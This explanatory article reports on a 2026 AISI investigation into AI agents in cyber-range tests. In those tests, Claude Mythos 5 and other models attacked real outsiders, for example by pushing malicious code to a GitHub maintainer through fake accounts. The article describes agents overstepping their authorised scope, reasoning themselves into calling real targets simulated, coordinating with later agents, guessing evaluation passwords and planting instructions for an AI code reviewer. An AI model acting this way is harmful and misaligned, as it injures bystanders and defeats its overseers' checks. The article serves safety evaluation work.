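In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It asked seven AI models to find a protected piece of data and ran the exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, a figure also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

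In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model first tried permitted methods and failed. The model then searched GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, for projects that the target network might use, and chose one without properly checking whether the network used it. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 submitted a harmful change and used fake accounts to press for its approval. An outside developer recognised the code as malicious, the maintainer never accepted it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

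No agent had to break out of anything to do this. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone, since AISI had not thought one necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also put the intended solution out of bounds. That may have pushed agents towards other routes, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

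Nine of 43 runs is about one in five, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and giving instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The fraction is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start.

In August, AISI could not say how likely the behaviour was in other settings, or to what extent the agent had believed its surroundings were fictional. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". If it attacked them because it mistook them for characters in the exercise, good evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by giving the model such evidence.

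### How the replay worked

When a long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, the software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary is then nearly all the model has to work from, so an investigator who edits it can change what the model has apparently learned without rewriting hundreds of earlier steps.

The replay had five steps:

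1. The researchers took the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful change, and produced a summary in the usual way.
2. They reworded the summary, which had misleadingly described real people and services as simulated. For example, they changed "personas" to "people".
3. They made 0, 2, 4 or more further edits, up to 16, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They chose the edits at random and checked that the combinations were compatible.
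4. They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns. Another model, Claude Opus 5, produced the tool results, using information from the original transcripts. Nothing had a connection to the internet.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

They ran step 4 25 times at each of the nine levels, or 225 times per model. They put the step 5 questions to separate copies of the model, so the questions could not influence what it did in step 4.

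Some edits added evidence, such as the fact that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. Among the blunter edits, one put the maintainer outside the authorised targets, one added a statement that the attack would have consequences for real people, and one added a statement that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the protected data.

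The rewording in step 2 applied to every version, including the one with zero edits, so the experiment has no exact replay of the original conditions. The baseline's summary was somewhat more accurate than the one Mythos 5 had in July. If this difference had any effect, it should have made attacks less likely.

Järviniemi and colleagues do not call their method metamorphic testing, and the comparison is not one they make. But the design has the parts of a directional test. The reworded summary is the source input, and the same summary with more edits is the follow-up input. If *a*(*k*) is the probability that the attack continues after *k* edits, a weak version of the test requires only that the evidence not make attacks more common:

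$$a(16) \le a(0)$$

A stronger version requires a drop of at least some meaningful size *δ*:

$$a(16) \le a(0) - \delta$$

An agent that attacks every time passes the weak version, so only the strong version shows whether the agent responds to the evidence. The strong version also requires very little agreement about ethics, since almost everyone would agree that learning a target is a real bystander is a reason to stop.

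### What Mythos 5 did

Mythos 5's answers changed as they should, and after about four edits on average, it stated more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. However, its actions did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 samples even with all 16 edits in place.

So Mythos 5 failed the strong version of the test. With 25 samples at each level, the edits could have reduced the true attack rate by up to about 13 percentage points without the experiment detecting it, but at least five in six attacks would still have continued.

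The "continued the attack" category covers completing, attempting, or preparing for a harmful action against the maintainer, so the 25 samples did not necessarily all end with malicious code on the maintainer's page. But agents that did not continue usually left their earlier harmful actions in place, so a run counted as stopping was not always a good outcome.

The researchers then kept the 16 edits and added a section to the summary. It repeated that the maintainer was real and out of scope, and told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%). The drop from 25 attacks to 3 is too large to be explained by chance.

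This resembles the conditional tendency described earlier. A direct prohibition was usually enough, while facts about the maintainer were not. Opus 4.7 had shown a similar pattern in Anthropic's replays of a different incident. However, the added section also differed from the other edits in its format and position. It had its own heading in capitals and came at the end of the summary, just before the model's next action, where reminders had also worked best in Anthropic's replays. Testing a neutral section of the same length in the same place would have shown how much of the effect came from the words.

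The remaining three attacks are harder to interpret because the instruction about scope appeared in the model's own notes. Such instructions normally come from the developer or user, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, and a model might reasonably give its notes less authority than an operator's message. This is a reason not to treat 12% as the rate at which Mythos 5 disobeys a direct order, but it hardly excuses attacking somebody after reading that they are real and off limits.

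The edited summary also contradicted itself. The compatibility check covered the edits, but the summary still contained the model's plan, which listed further steps in the attack and the tools it had prepared. After all 16 edits, the summary described the maintainer as a real outsider and then listed ways to attack them. In one run that the researchers quote, Mythos 5 noted the conflicting statements in its reasoning before it carried on. Some of its persistence may therefore come from a general habit of following its own plan. An investigator could measure this by removing the plan and keeping the facts, but Järviniemi and colleagues do not report such a test.

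### The gap between answers and actions

The simplest explanation of the July attack was that Mythos 5 lacked the information to see that the maintainer was real, or could not work it out. The replays are strong evidence against this as a full explanation. When the summary contained the information, the model could conclude that the maintainer was real, but it still went ahead with the attack.

The model may not have considered harm at all until somebody asked, so the gap does not prove that it weighed the harm and decided to cause it. The question is itself an edit, because it mentions harm to a real person while the rest of the text is about accounts and code. The transcripts give some support to the idea that the model had not considered harm. Between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An agent is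 dangerous in either case, but a well-timed reminder might stop one that has not considered the harm and fail to stop one that has considered it and continued.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent for Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of models an investigator would report as inconsistent therefore depends partly on which question they ask.

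Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because testing it would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### Motivated reasoning

The investigators also conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning here that it reached a conclusion because that conclusion allowed the task to continue rather than because the evidence supported it. Much of their evidence comes from the arguments the model gave when asked whether the maintainer was real.

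The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. The most common, present in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent or a staged character. But many human programmers keep such a file. Another argument, in 34% of responses, was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the developer's account must be part of it. This assumes that the attack was the intended solution, which is the point in dispute. In 12% of responses, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial, although the year was 2026.

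Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable models from Anthropic, so lack of ability is not a good explanation. All the ones the researchers observed also supported the same conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated.

That last point is weaker than it sounds. The maintainer was real, so any argument that led the model to a wrong answer had to favour simulation, and people are less likely to notice bad arguments for a true conclusion. A fairer test would reverse the incentive by making the maintainer a staged character whom it would be a waste of time to attack. The investigator could then see whether the model wrongly concludes that the maintainer is real.

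A second experiment provides better evidence. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack progressed, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking them would help with the task. The number of invalid arguments also rose. The answers mostly moved against the evidence. Opus 5 reviewed the tool results without the agent's reasoning and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six and supported a link in one.

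The gap between the model's answers and its actions depends on when somebody asks. Its answers contradicted the attack at the start of the replay, but later moved towards agreeing with it. An investigator who interviewed the model only at the end might find that its answers matched its actions, and wrongly conclude that an honest mistake had caused the attack.

One limit of the experiment is that Opus 5 both produced the tool results and judged what they showed. The drift may also have a simpler cause than a bias towards finishing the task. A long record of an agent attacking somebody without objection looks more like an exercise than a real crime, so the conclusion could follow from the recorded actions, without any preference for a convenient answer.

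In another test, the researchers told models to investigate the maintainer and report what they found. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. The whole investigation took place in a simulated environment, so it is unclear what a reasonable model should have concluded.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that the bias is most likely towards completing tasks, and that training may have favoured models whose conclusions let them finish. They describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect. It comes from the statements of the model under investigation, and they have no training records to compare it with. The attack rates are better supported because they depend mainly on what the model did. If the explanation is right, the reasoning of a model like this would make its actions look legitimate,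 so anyone who reads transcripts to detect harmful behaviour could miss it. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack for that reason.

### One hundred other scenarios

All the replays came from one transcript, so AISI used 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the behaviour was more general. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI built them. A language model wrote the scenarios, each with a stated target and limits on what was in scope. Most began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Opus 5 again simulated the environment, this time for up to 200 turns.

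In the typical severe run described in the study, the next steps suggested in the notes did not include a supply-chain attack, and Mythos 5 proposed one unprompted. This partly answers the objection that the model was only following a plan already in its notes.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on these scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

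| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
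| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The July attack was clearly not a fluke for Mythos 5. The 500 runs are not 500 independent tests, because each scenario ran several times, but the margin of error on the 60% attack rate is at most about 10 percentage points either way. The average doesn't show whether Mythos 5 attacked in some runs of nearly every scenario or in every run of some scenarios.

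AISI gave the scenario writer guidance on which situations were likely to produce attacks on outsiders, and every scenario began after the permitted methods had failed. The 60% therefore does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders in an ordinary hacking exercise. The study also did not include matched versions in which the exercise was easy to solve, so it cannot show how much the repeated failure contributed.

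GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might succeed. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because its long reasoning used up its text limit before the simulation was due to end in 153 of 200 runs. It had created a fake identity in 27% of runs.

Several models did much better in the 100 scenarios than in the replays of the July incident. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever delivered an attack in the scenarios, yet both often continued Mythos 5's attack when they started from its summary. Part of the difference is that the replays also counted preparation. In addition, a model had to think of the attack and begin it in the scenarios, whereas another model had already done both in the replays. A low rate in one setting does not predict a low rate in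 the other, and Anthropic had found the same with Opus 5 in its own incidents.

### GPT-6 Astra and an explicit limit

In September, Souly and colleagues had reported a 29% rate of attempted delivery for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The October study found a rate of 32%. The September figure came from five runs of each scenario and the October figure from three, and chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap.

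The institute also ran a directional test on the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had attacked most often in early testing. It added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." to the user's message. The most severe kind of attack fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). This is a cleaner edit than the prohibition in the Mythos 5 replays, because it is one short sentence placed where a model's limits would normally be stated.

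The same ten scenarios show how an apparently neutral part of a test can affect the result. In 82% of runs, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. No person was there to reply, so the software sent an automated message, standard in tests of this kind, telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the model treated this as permission, sometimes after stating that the message was automated. Real users may also leave agents to run unattended, but finding out how GPT-6 Astra behaves under supervision would require replacing the message with an actual refusal and running the scenarios again.

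Souly and colleagues also wrote some scenarios that didn't start from a summary, to check whether the results depended on having one. GPT-6 Astra still took unauthorised actions in these, including setting up fake accounts. The team had selected these scenarios because GPT-5.6 Sol often misbehaved in them, so the rates are not comparable with those from the other scenarios.

### Awareness of the simulation and of the test

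Everything in the 100 scenarios was simulated. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident.

A rough check is possible for Mythos 5. Even if every run in which it called its tool results fabricated ended in an attack, and none of those attacks would have happened in a convincing environment, removing them would lower its attack rate by less than 10 percentage points and leave it above 50%. The same check doesn't help with GPT-6 Astra, because all of its attacks could fall within the 89%.

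The check covers only suspicion that a model states, and only one kind of it. A model can also suspect that its tools are real but that a website such as GitHub is a copy built for the exercise. Most models raised this possibility in more than half of their runs, though every model except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

Souly and colleagues still consider GPT-6 Astra's behaviour concerning. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real, and the model sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one run it called a string fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the string had 64. Statements like this may have been justifications for the attack rather than its cause.

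A model's claim to be in a simulation is weak evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. They recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model has called its surroundings fake. This is a sensible precaution, but a rate measured in a simulation still can't be taken as the rate in real use.

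Recognising a safety test would distort the results in the other direction. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that the exercise might be an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often, both unprompted and when asked, and they were also the ones that rarely or never attacked. Their low attack rates may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

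### Anthropic's assessment and the outside review

Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, the same day as AISI. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations used different methods, and both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models were far less aggressive. They had shared transcripts and discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

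Anthropic also examined the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task. In six, the model repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the evaluation. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. These runs extend the evidence beyond the one transcript AISI replayed, although some may be connected through the accounts and messages that agents left for one another.

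Anthropic considered the main attack about as serious as the earlier incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. It thought the model had departed somewhat less from the task in the new case, because it had tried permitted methods first.

The two organisations differ mainly on why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. Both explanations could be true, and neither organisation claims to have proven its own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its explanation, but it also has the training records that AISI would need to check that explanation.

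The results so far do not settle whether better training or suspicion of a test explains the newer Claude models' restraint. When these models held back, their reasoning mostly cited harm or scope, which is what better training should produce, but a model that suspects a test might give the same reasons. After reading transcripts from the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues thought that Opus 5.5's clean record might be partly due to its awareness of being tested. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much worse when they took over an attack already under way. If training explains their low rates in the 100 scenarios, its benefit did not fully extend to that situation. AISI could try to separate the two explanations by varying how much the replays look like a test.

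METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is due to review the evidence. AISI is giving it the transcripts of the July incident. Anthropic signed a separate agreement covering its own earlier incidents. That agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published either review by early December 2026.
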